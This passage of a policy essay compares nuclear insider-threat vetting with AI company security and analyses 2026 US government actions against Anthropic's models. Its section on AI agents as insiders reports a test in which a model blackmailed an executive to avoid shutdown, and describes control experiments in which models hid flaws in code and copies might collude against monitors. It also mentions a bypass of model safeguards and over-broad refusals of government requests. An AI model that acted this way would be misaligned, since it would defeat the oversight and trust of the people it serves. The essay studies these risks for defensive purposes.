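Commanders removed about 66,000 people over the 16 years. Drug abuse was the most common reason, at 30%, and alcohol abuse accounted for 11%. Most of the others had broken the law, neglected their duties, or shown a poor attitude or signs of mental instability. Abrams thinks the removal rate fell mainly because fewer people used drugs after the armed forces introduced drug testing and a "zero tolerance" policy in 1981.

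These figures show that commanders used the programme, but not how much harm it prevented. Disloyalty was not one of the six official grounds for removal, and most people who smoke marijuana would never sabotage a missile. Nobody knows how many of the 66,000 would have done something dangerous.

*Performance Monitoring Program* (Condon, Mirick and colleagues, 2022) gives more recent figures for civilian plants, covering about 580,000 drug and alcohol tests from 2016 to 2019. The figures imply 1,100 to 1,200 violations a year, or about 0.8% of tests. More than a quarter of the violations were attempts to cheat, for example by handing in synthetic urine. Cheating seems more relevant to security than the drug use itself, because the worker has planned a deception against the employer and carried it out.

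In random tests, contractors tried to cheat about 30 times as often as the plants' own employees. The researchers counted 220 attempts in 92,021 tests of contractors and 11 in 137,710 tests of employees. Each year, operators must carry out enough random tests to equal half of their covered workforce, but they can meet this target by testing more employees and fewer contractors. Many plants tested contractors at a rate of only 30–49%, so they were checking the riskier group less.

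In June 2026, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Modernizing Security Requirements* proposed lowering the random testing rate for most employees to 25%. The law firm Pillsbury notes that the rate would stay at 50% for contractors and for employees in critical jobs. Plants could also use saliva tests more widely. Substituting a fake sample is much harder with these tests because the collector watches the worker give saliva. AI companies could learn from the higher testing rate for contractors, since they employ contractors too, and an outside partner built the badly configured tests behind Anthropic's break-ins.

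### Warnings that nobody passed on

Between January 1989 and January 1990, four men linked to the Bangor submarine base in Washington State killed themselves or other people. All four had passed the military's reliability checks. One was an 18-year-old marine who shot himself in a guard tower after talking about suicide for weeks. Another, Shyam Drizpaul, helped operate a submarine's missile controls. He killed two crewmates and a shop assistant, then himself. People had known that he drank heavily, carried an unregistered gun and claimed to be a trained assassin, but nobody told his superiors. These cases show that the screening missed dangerous people, but not that any of them came close to causing a nuclear disaster.

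Bunn and Sagan found that staff at civilian plants also failed to report warning signs. Sharif Mobley worked at five American nuclear plants between 2002 and 2008. He called non-Muslim colleagues "infidels" and warned members of his union about a possible holy war, but apparently none of them reported it. Yemen arrested him in 2010 on suspicion of involvement with al-Qaeda. He could move around the plants without an escort, but not in the vital areas, and this restriction partly made up for the failure to report him.

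Organisations can ignore warnings even when many people have seen them. Nidal Hasan, an army psychiatrist, openly defended suicide bombing for years before he killed 13 people at Fort Hood, Texas, in 2009. His superiors gave him good reviews. They needed psychiatrists, found the removal process burdensome and knew that he would soon move to another base. An AI company would face similar temptations if it were short of researchers and a troublesome one might soon join a competitor.

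*NC3 Insider Threats* (Schouten, 2019) reports that in 97% of one set of 49 computer sabotage cases, managers or colleagues had noticed worrying behaviour beforehand. The researchers only studied people who went on to commit sabotage, so the figure doesn't show how many harmless people also worry their colleagues. Suppose a workforce of 10,000 includes 10 saboteurs, and colleagues worry about nearly all of them and 5% of everyone else. They would then have concerns about roughly 500 harmless people. Better reporting would still help, but someone would have to investigate those 500 fairly.

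Background checks can also fail because people change after they are hired. Schouten reports that more insiders seem to turn against their employer after joining than to join with bad intentions. Leonid Smirnov had worked at a Russian nuclear plant for many years before he stole 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium in 1992. Criminals can also force honest employees to help them. The Northern Bank in Belfast required two managers to open its vault together, but in 2004 thieves took both managers' families hostage and stole £26 million.

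Insiders may also know how the checks work. Robert Hanssen, an FBI analyst who spied for Moscow, searched the bureau's database for his own name to see whether anyone suspected him, and avoided jobs that required a polygraph test. The people who design an AI company's monitoring would likewise know how it works, so Bunn and Sagan's advice to watch the guardians especially closely applies to them too.

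Bunn and Sagan draw ten lessons from such cases, most of which advise against relying on any single safeguard. They also recommend treating staff well. In one study of computer sabotage, 92% of the attacks followed a bad experience at work, such as a demotion or a dispute. A fair complaints process is cheap and burdens nobody. Because Bunn and Sagan deliberately chose failures, their guide can't show how often vetting works, and it leaves out any spies who never applied for a nuclear job because of the checks.

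### Nine years of an unfinished programme

A vetting scheme also needs an organisation to carry it out. In 2014, the Energy Department set up an Insider Threat Program to combine what its security, counterintelligence and personnel offices knew about the same people. More than eight years later, according to GAO, the department still had not implemented seven required measures. Outside reviewers had made nearly 50 findings and recommendations, but the department had no formal way to track what it did about them.

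GAO blamed divided responsibility and a lack of resource planning. The programme's senior official worked in the security office, while a separate counterintelligence office analysed and responded to incidents. The budget included no money for contractors at the weapons sites to do their share of the work, even though contractors make up most of the department's workforce of more than 130,000. The department accepted all seven of GAO's recommendations.

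The older protections, such as clearances, guards and the reliability programme, stayed in place, so bomb material was still protected. But the department has handled nuclear secrets for decades and has strong reasons to take insiders seriously. A legislature that ordered AI companies to set up similar programmes should expect slow progress unless it also paid for inspections.

### Ten spies among 10,000 staff

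Even a well-run programme has to find a few dangerous people among thousands of harmless ones. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) uses a hypothetical group of 10,000 government employees, 10 of them spies, to show what this means for lie detectors. It assumes a test that scores 0.9 for accuracy, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect test scores 1. That is more accurate than the evidence justified.

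The examiner can choose how suspicious a reading must be before someone fails.

| Setting | Spies who fail | Spies who pass | Innocent people who fail | Innocent people who pass |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sensitive | 8 | 2 | 1,598 | 8,392 |
| Cautious | 2 | 8 | 39 | 9,951 |

With the sensitive setting, the chance that someone who fails is a spy is

8 / (8 + 1,598) ≈ 0.5%.

Among 10 spies and 9,990 innocent people, 80% of the spies and 16% of the innocent people fail the test. That is 8 spies and about 1,600 innocent people, so almost everyone who fails is innocent. On the cautious setting, nearly all the innocent people pass, but so do 8 of the 10 spies.

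A second test would help if its errors were independent of the first test's. If all 1,606 people who failed took an equally accurate test of this kind, about 6 spies and 256 innocent people would fail again, so roughly one in 40 of those who failed twice would be a spy. In practice, someone who failed the first test because of nerves would probably be nervous the second time. The National Research Council pointed out that doctors can often follow a crude screening test with a more accurate one, but the polygraph had no such follow-up. It concluded that the polygraph was too inaccurate for agencies to rely on in screening staff, although fear of the test might deter some spies or lead them to confess.

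The Energy Department changed its policy as a result. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*, an October 2006 rule ended polygraph screening that had no specific cause. Workers in certain jobs may still have to take a polygraph test as part of a counterintelligence evaluation.

The same arithmetic applies to any test for a rare kind of person, including background checks and software that flags unusual behaviour. It suggests that an AI company should first reduce the number of people with access to its model weights. The sensitive test would wrongly fail about 800 people if 5,000 employees had access, but only about eight if 50 did, and the company could then investigate each case properly.

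### Oppenheimer and the people a system wrongly rejects

J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who led the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos, is the best-known person to lose a security clearance. The Atomic Energy Commission suspended his in December 1953, citing his past links with communists and his opposition to a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb. A three-member board heard the case in April and May 1954. It found him loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance. The commission agreed by four votes to one, a day before his consulting contract was due to end.

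The hearing was unfair in ways that a modern system could repeat. The board studied FBI files that Oppenheimer's lawyers could not see. His lead lawyer had no clearance and had to leave the room when witnesses discussed secrets. The FBI also listened to Oppenheimer's conversations with his lawyers and passed information to the commission. In December 2022, 55 years after Oppenheimer died, Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm annulled the decision because the commission had broken its own rules. She did not reconsider whether he deserved a clearance.

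The wartime checks had missed real spies at Los Alamos. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born British physicist, gave the Soviet Union detailed information about the bomb and did not confess until 1950. The system therefore made both errors in the polygraph table, and the wrongful rejection deprived the government of one of its most experienced advisers.

Today's Energy Department rules let a worker challenge the loss of a reliability certificate, and a senior official can overturn the decision. But the instruction to resolve any doubt against the worker still makes mistakes likely. That instruction may be reasonable for someone who handles nuclear explosives, but it would be much harder to justify for a software engineer who could lose her career in frontier AI because a supervisor thought she looked stressed.

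Rules on nationality exclude people without examining them. By 1991, the Defense Department was reserving its most sensitive nuclear posts for US citizens and nationals. Schouten cites a 2008 report by the Defense Science Board, which advises the department. The report listed the citizenship requirement among the reasons the nuclear weapons programme lacked staff. Competition from private companies and a shortage of science graduates also contributed, so it is hard to tell how much difference the requirement made.

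The wartime bomb project depended on foreigners. Enrico Fermi was still an Italian citizen when he led the team that started the first nuclear reactor in 1942. A citizens-only rule would have excluded him and Fuchs, but not Theodore Hall, an American-born physicist at Los Alamos who also passed secrets to the Soviet Union. In a study of Americans who spied between 1990 and 2007, summarised by Schouten, 57% acted out of divided loyalties and only 7% purely for money. That supports asking staff about foreign ties, but not using citizenship as a substitute.

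AI companies would lose more from a bar on foreign staff than the weapons laboratories do. MacroPolo, a think tank, estimated that about 38% of leading AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had earned their first degree in China, and about 37% in the United States. Some of those educated in China have since become US citizens, but a bar like the one in the US order of June 2026 could still remove a large part of a research team.

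### Locks come before trust

The nuclear industry has always combined vetting with controls on the material itself. Plants keep bomb-grade material in vaults, weigh it, record every transfer, seal the containers and use radiation detectors to check people as they leave. If a trusted employee steals uranium, the theft should show up as a gap in the accounts or set off an alarm at the door.

The Department of Energy's reliability programme, which requires yearly psychological assessments, gives priority to limiting workers' access to nuclear material. Before managers add a job to the programme, they must consider whether tighter physical or administrative controls would make that unnecessary. If so, and if the controls are practicable, they must use them instead.

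These controls fail too. Smirnov took his uranium in small amounts, and the plant wrote it off as normal processing loss, for which it allowed about 3%. Police caught him by chance when they arrested his neighbours for stealing batteries. Researchers who studied 120 types of tamper-proof seal found a way to defeat every one, in about five minutes on average. Staff at one Russian institute switched off the more sensitive of two radiation detectors every Thursday because medical work next door kept setting it off, so every insider knew when it would be off.

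A thief must usually get past the material accounts, the seals, the detectors and a watching colleague without arousing suspicion. These layers can work together even if each is fairly weak, as long as they fail for different reasons. The nuclear record is therefore a poor argument for vetting alone, because it can't show how well vetting would have worked without the other safeguards.

### What an AI company could count

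Model weights are harder to account for than uranium because someone can steal them by copying the file, which leaves the original unchanged. The owner of uranium can discover a theft by weighing what is left.

A company can instead count what leaves the building. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters, each stored in one byte, so the weights fill a terabyte. Over a connection of 10 gigabits a second, a thief could copy them in about 13 minutes. Now suppose the servers normally send customers 10 billion tokens of text a day, at about four bytes each, or 40 gigabytes. If the company blocks anything much above that, and the thief hides the weights in 3% of the traffic, as Smirnov hid his uranium in the plant's losses, the theft takes

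10^12 / (0.03 × 4 × 10^10) ≈ 830 days.

By then the model would be badly out of date. The thief could finish sooner by compressing the weights, or avoid the limit altogether by carrying out a storage drive, but a company can lock up its drives and count them.

The company could also store the weights only in encrypted form and keep the key inside tamper-resistant hardware, so that a stolen copy would be useless without the key. Similarly, the US government has pressed countries to ship plutonium and highly enriched uranium in forms that need chemical processing before anyone could build a bomb with them. A two-person rule could then protect the encryption key.

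Some technical controls are already in use. Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it limited how much data could leave the systems holding its model weights and required two people to approve access to them. But in its security standard at the time, Anthropic did not commit to stopping employees who already had access to systems that process the weights. Nuclear employers vet insiders with this kind of access most carefully, so vetting and technical controls would each cover some of the risk that the other does not.

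Traffic limits and encryption would do little to protect ideas. A description of a better training method might fill a few pages, which an employee could email, photograph or remember. The company would have to rely mainly on choosing its staff carefully and telling fewer of them about the method, and the polygraph arithmetic suggests that telling fewer people would work better. A traffic limit also wouldn't stop distillation, because the rival learns from answers that the company intended to send.

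### AI systems as insiders

AI agents now do much of the work at leading companies, with access to code, internal messages and sometimes the systems that train other models. An agent with those permissions fits the usual definition of an insider. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment: How LLMs Could Be Insider Threats* (2025) tested 16 models from several developers in an imaginary company. In one test, the model read emails revealing that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs. The researchers had designed the situation to leave few other options, and they knew of no such case in real use. The result is therefore weak evidence of how often agents would misbehave in ordinary work, though the same behavior in an exercise would disqualify a human applicant from clearance.

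Redwood Research, a nonprofit, adapted security methods to this problem in *AI Control* (Greenblatt, Shlegeris and colleagues, 2023). The researchers assumed that a capable model might be trying to sabotage its work, and asked how a company could still use it safely. In their experiments, GPT-4 wrote computer programs and sometimes tried to hide a flaw in them. GPT-3.5, a weaker model that the researchers considered more trustworthy, read each program and rated how suspicious it looked. Human reviewers had time to check only a few programs, so they checked the ones rated most suspicious.

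Most nuclear measures have a rough equivalent for AI agents.

| Nuclear measure | Equivalent for an AI agent | Main difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clearance | Tests before the agent gets access | The model may recognise the test |
| Yearly review | New tests for each version, plus constant monitoring | Versions change every few weeks |
| Two-person rule | Approval by a person or a second model | Copies of one model may share the same fault |
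| Random drug tests | Planted opportunities to misbehave | The model may learn to spot them |
| Removal | Cutting off access for every copy | The company may depend on the agent |

The two-person rule needs the most care when applied to AI models. In one database of insider crimes that Bunn and Sagan cite, about 10% involved several insiders working together. Human conspirators have to find and trust each other, but two copies of the same model may misbehave in the same way without communicating. The Redwood researchers also tried using GPT-4 to check its own work. To test for collusion, they mixed in programs they knew were flawed and measured whether the checking copy flagged them.

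In some respects, AI agents are easier to vet than people. A company can put the same model through a situation thousands of times, record everything it does and read its messages without invading anyone's privacy. A false alarm wastes a reviewer's time but doesn't end a career like Oppenheimer's, so the company can use a much more sensitive test. But there can still be more alarms than reviewers can handle. If agents take a million actions a day and a monitor wrongly flags 0.4% of the harmless ones, it will raise about 4,000 false alarms daily. Guards at the Y-12 nuclear weapons plant in Tennessee had grown so used to false alarms that in 2012 they ignored several real ones, and an 82-year-old nun and two other protesters reached the wall of a building that stored bomb-grade uranium.

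The Energy Department's practice of looking first for ways to block access would therefore suit AI agents well. An agent that fixes bugs in a website doesn't need to read the weights or change the monitoring system, and a company that withholds those permissions has fewer actions to watch. Agents that train other models can't work without such access, so the company would have to rely much more on tests and monitoring for them.

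## Who decides, and by what rules: the US order of June 2026

On 12 June 2026, the US government barred all foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, from using two of the company's AI models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The rule was capability-targeted because it applied to named models, but it restricted access by nationality, without the individual vetting that nuclear employers require before letting workers near bomb material. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls the order the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

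### Eighteen days in June

Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order on the most capable models. It set up a voluntary review and disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

The letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had sent it to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Anthropic would need a licence to send either model abroad or to give any foreign person access, even inside the United States. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because a company in Chicago with a Canadian employee would have had to keep that employee away from the models, and Anthropic had no quick way to ensure this. Within hours, Anthropic disabled both models worldwide. Its other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available, according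 to the law firm Greenberg Traurig.

On 26 June, Lutnick sent a second letter. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter exempted "certain trusted partners" and their foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, along with Anthropic's own foreign employees. Access still depended on who a person was, but now partly on who employed them. The letter offered no exemption for Fable 5, the consumer model. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored the models the next day.

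### Two accounts of the danger

David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead AI official, gave the government's side, saying that a "highly credible trusted partner" of both Anthropic and the government had shown how to get around Fable's safeguards. Reports identified the partner as Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. According to Sacks, the method could make a cyber weapon work, and the government used export controls only after Anthropic refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. RANE (2026), a risk consultancy, adds that the White House worried about Chinese access to Mythos 5.

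Anthropic described a narrow flaw that had exposed a few minor software vulnerabilities. It said the government had known about these vulnerabilities before Fable's release, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too. It also said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position.

An independent tester could have settled much of this by running the same method on Fable and GPT-5.5. Even if Sacks was right, nationality was a poor way to decide who could use the models. An American criminal could have exploited the flaw as easily as a foreign one. The ban makes more sense as a way to keep the models from Chinese intelligence, but it also shut out Canadians and Britons, and a foreign agency could have used an American's account. Rozenshtein points out that a ban on foreign staff might also exclude some of the researchers needed to fix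 the problem.

Some people suspected the order was a vendetta against Anthropic. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who was already fighting Anthropic in court, celebrated the order. But two weeks later the government also asked OpenAI to limit a release, which suggests it was worried about more than one company.

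### Is using a hosted model an export?

The Commerce Department acted through an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it now needs a licence. Such letters take effect at once, without public rulemaking. The department had used them before to block chip sales to China.

It cited two legal grounds. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the department require a licence if an item might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown thinks the reported hacking abilities gave the department some factual basis for that concern, but knows of no precedent for using the regulation to require licences for every foreign person in the world.

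Both grounds also require an export. Suppose a Canadian engineer in Seattle works for Anthropic and can copy the model weights. Giving her that access probably counts as a "release" of technology, and therefore as a deemed export to Canada. Now suppose she works for a customer and types a question into Fable. She gets an answer but never sees the model's weights, design or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat this as a release of the model.

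The department's past statements support that view. In 2016 it wrote that merely potential access to a technology is not a release. Mayer Brown cites three of the department's advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which treated remote use of cloud software as outside the export rules. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to bring remote access under export control. The bill would have been largely unnecessary if the department already had that power.

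The department's best reply is probably that access gradually gives the technology away by making distillation possible. The Harvard Law Review essay responds that engineers can sometimes work backwards from ordinary software's object code to its source code, yet the regulations don't treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export. Distillation also usually takes a very large number of questions, so it would be a better reason to limit bulk use than to stop one engineer from asking one question.

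Rozenshtein also suggests that the controlled technology could be a model's dangerous answers. The export rules cover information needed to develop or use controlled items, which include some tools for cyberattacks. An answer that explained how to build such a tool might qualify. But the letter restricted the models as a whole and didn't identify any controlled item that their answers would help someone build.

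The department therefore had a fairly strong claim to control the weights but a weak one to control access. Controlling the weights would have done little about the danger Sacks described, because customers never receive the weights. It would mainly have affected Anthropic's foreign staff.

On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. It argued that the department had exceeded its authority and that Fable's answers were "informational materials", which a separate law on economic sanctions protects from government control. The 2018 act exempts decisions made under it from the usual statute on court review of agencies, so a challenger must rely on narrower arguments like these. The government lifted the controls a week later, before any court had ruled on whether they were lawful. Bernstein's encryption case also ended without a final ruling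 on that question.

### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 on 26 June, the day of Lutnick's second letter. It had planned an open launch, but at the government's request it gave the model only to a small group of partners and told the government who they were. Sam Altman called this "bad news". Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a broad release, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

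OpenAI agreed to the delay, which was short, but it had just watched the government shut down a competitor's best models, so it is hard to know how free the company felt to refuse. A request also leaves less to challenge in court than an order does. To bring a stronger challenge, OpenAI would have had to refuse and wait for the government to act.

The June order was supposed to make such reviews more regular. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* sets out the steps. The National Security Agency applies the classified hacking benchmark. If a model is "covered", the government gets access for 30 days before the developer gives the model to other "trusted partners", which the developer and the government choose together. The access period was reportedly cut from a planned 90 days.

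The order doesn't specify who counts as a trusted partner, how long the partners' early access lasts, or when everyone else may use the model. In principle, a developer and the government could restrict a model indefinitely to partners they choose. The essay argues that leading AI companies may like this arrangement because they would help write the rules and their smaller competitors would not.

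The administration reportedly finished the detailed framework in early August but didn't publish it. Several senators asked for details, but The Information reported in November that the administration was still refusing to release any. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, imagines a president secretly approving the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election and rejecting the Democratic one. Nobody has shown that anything like this happened, but without published criteria, a rejected organisation couldn't tell whether officials had treated it differently from others.

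### Power over a named company

The government's other dispute with Anthropic concerned the company itself. In autumn 2025, the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, told Anthropic to let it use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February 2026, Hegseth gave the company three days to drop those two as well. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might endanger national security. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act, a law for securing essential supplies, to make Anthropic provide Claude without the restrictions.

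Anthropic refused. On 27 February, Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it. In early March, Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a risk under two laws. Anthropic sued in two courts, because only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, can hear challenges under one of the laws.

The California case came first. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its views and denied it a fair process. The government's whole rationale was a four-page memo written after two of the three actions it was meant to justify. The memo relied heavily on a claim, later abandoned by the government, that Anthropic had secret access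 to Claude on military systems. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings outsiders can't inspect. Its remaining argument was that it couldn't trust Anthropic, partly because of what the company had told the press.

The department had trusted Anthropic enough to give it a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, when both restrictions were already in place. It kept negotiating a contract with the company after the designation. Lin said the department was free to choose another supplier but not to impose such broad penalties.

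On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit ruled the other way, by two votes to one, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas held that the second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, doesn't require bad intent. The law covers the risk that someone might "sabotage" or "otherwise manipulate" a system. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that the majority read "manipulate" to mean no more than skilfully controlling something, and asked what Anthropic does, "not *why*". The majority also rejected the retaliation claim. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's fear of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during a military operation.

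Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had written the law to stop hostile actors who use deception, and warned that the majority's reading would cover any supplier willing to enforce contract terms the department considered unreasonable. CCIA, a technology trade group that had filed a brief supporting Anthropic, agrees with her. Rozenshtein had also filed a brief supporting Anthropic, according to the docket in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

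The military has a real interest here. Thayer (2026), who had filed a brief for the government, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vital supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. Anthropic's two restrictions were only contract terms, and Lin found that the company had no technical means of enforcing them. But models can also refuse requests because of how their developers trained them. In 2025, Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic then worked with the agency to resolve the problem. The risk of such refusals is a good reason to test a model before relying on it in combat, or to buy a different one, but it doesn't explain why a contractor should have to stop using Claude for work unrelated to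 the military.

The two rulings concern different laws, so both can stand for now. The Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own supply chain, but Lin blocked the government-wide ban and the wider boycott by contractors. The courts still disagree about whether the government was retaliating. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government would probably appeal against Lin's decision. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case, which was still open in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

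### A statute, voluntary testing or no licensing

Rozenshtein wants Congress to set standards and a procedure if the government is going to switch frontier models on and off. Days before the letter arrived, Amodei had similarly argued that the government should be able to block a model if outside assessment found unacceptable risks, but with protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". The Center for American Progress would give the president a temporary power to restrict a model, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional vote to overturn the decision.

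A time limit could solve much of the problem. If an emergency order expired after 14 days unless a judge extended it, the government could still have acted within hours on 12 June, but by 26 June it would have had to show a judge its evidence about the flaw, and Anthropic could have answered. A statute has risks too. Just Security's essay suggests that a compulsory version of the June framework could entrench the leading companies. Congress could also make things worse by passing only the Remote Access Security Act, which would strengthen the department's legal authority without requiring it to show that a particular model is dangerous.

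Voluntary testing is quicker to set up, and 30 days of early access could help defenders fix software before attackers get the model. But it depends on companies' cooperation. If Sacks's account is right, Anthropic refused to fix a serious flaw, and a purely voluntary scheme could not have forced it to. If the government keeps export controls in reserve for companies that refuse, the scheme is no longer really voluntary.

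Opponents of licensing could cite the episode as proof that officials shouldn't have this power at all, and their position has some force, because the government cut off every customer over a disputed flaw. But the June order had already disclaimed mandatory licensing, and the Commerce Department still used a different law ten days later. To rule out licensing, Congress would have to limit the export powers too, for example by writing the department's old opinions on cloud software into law. The government would then have no quick way to stop a company from offering a model that really was dangerous.

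Mayer Brown suggests a smaller change under existing law. The department could publish the technical features that make a model a concern and apply the same criteria to every developer. This would prevent the department from singling out one company, but it wouldn't settle whether access to a model counts as an export.

### The target or the discretion

The government used three kinds of pressure in 2026, each with a different target.

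| | Commerce letter | GPT-5.6 request | Supply-chain designation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Target | Two models | One model | One company |
| Published standard | None for dangerous models | None | A statutory definition that judges read differently |
| Duration | 18 days | 12 days | Since March |
| Court rulings | None | None | One for each side |

In every case, officials had wide discretion and people worried about favouritism or punishment, so most of the fault seems to lie in the discretion. Replacing rules on models with rules on companies wouldn't have helped, since the designation gave Anthropic's critics in government at least as much room to punish it as the export letter did.

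But the nationality ban was a separate mistake. A statute with clear standards and prompt court review could still bar every foreigner, which would still cause a worldwide shutdown or the loss of researchers a company needs. A better order would have required Anthropic to block the dangerous use for everyone, or to withdraw the model until it could.

Naming a particular model is easier to defend, because a flaw in one model may need attention sooner than a general rule could be made. Such an order can also end once the flaw is fixed. If the problem is a way around Fable's safeguards, Anthropic can fix it, a tester can check the fix and the government can lift the order. A designation based on distrust of a company has no equivalent test, and Anthropic's surest way to end it would probably have been to accept the contract terms it had refused.
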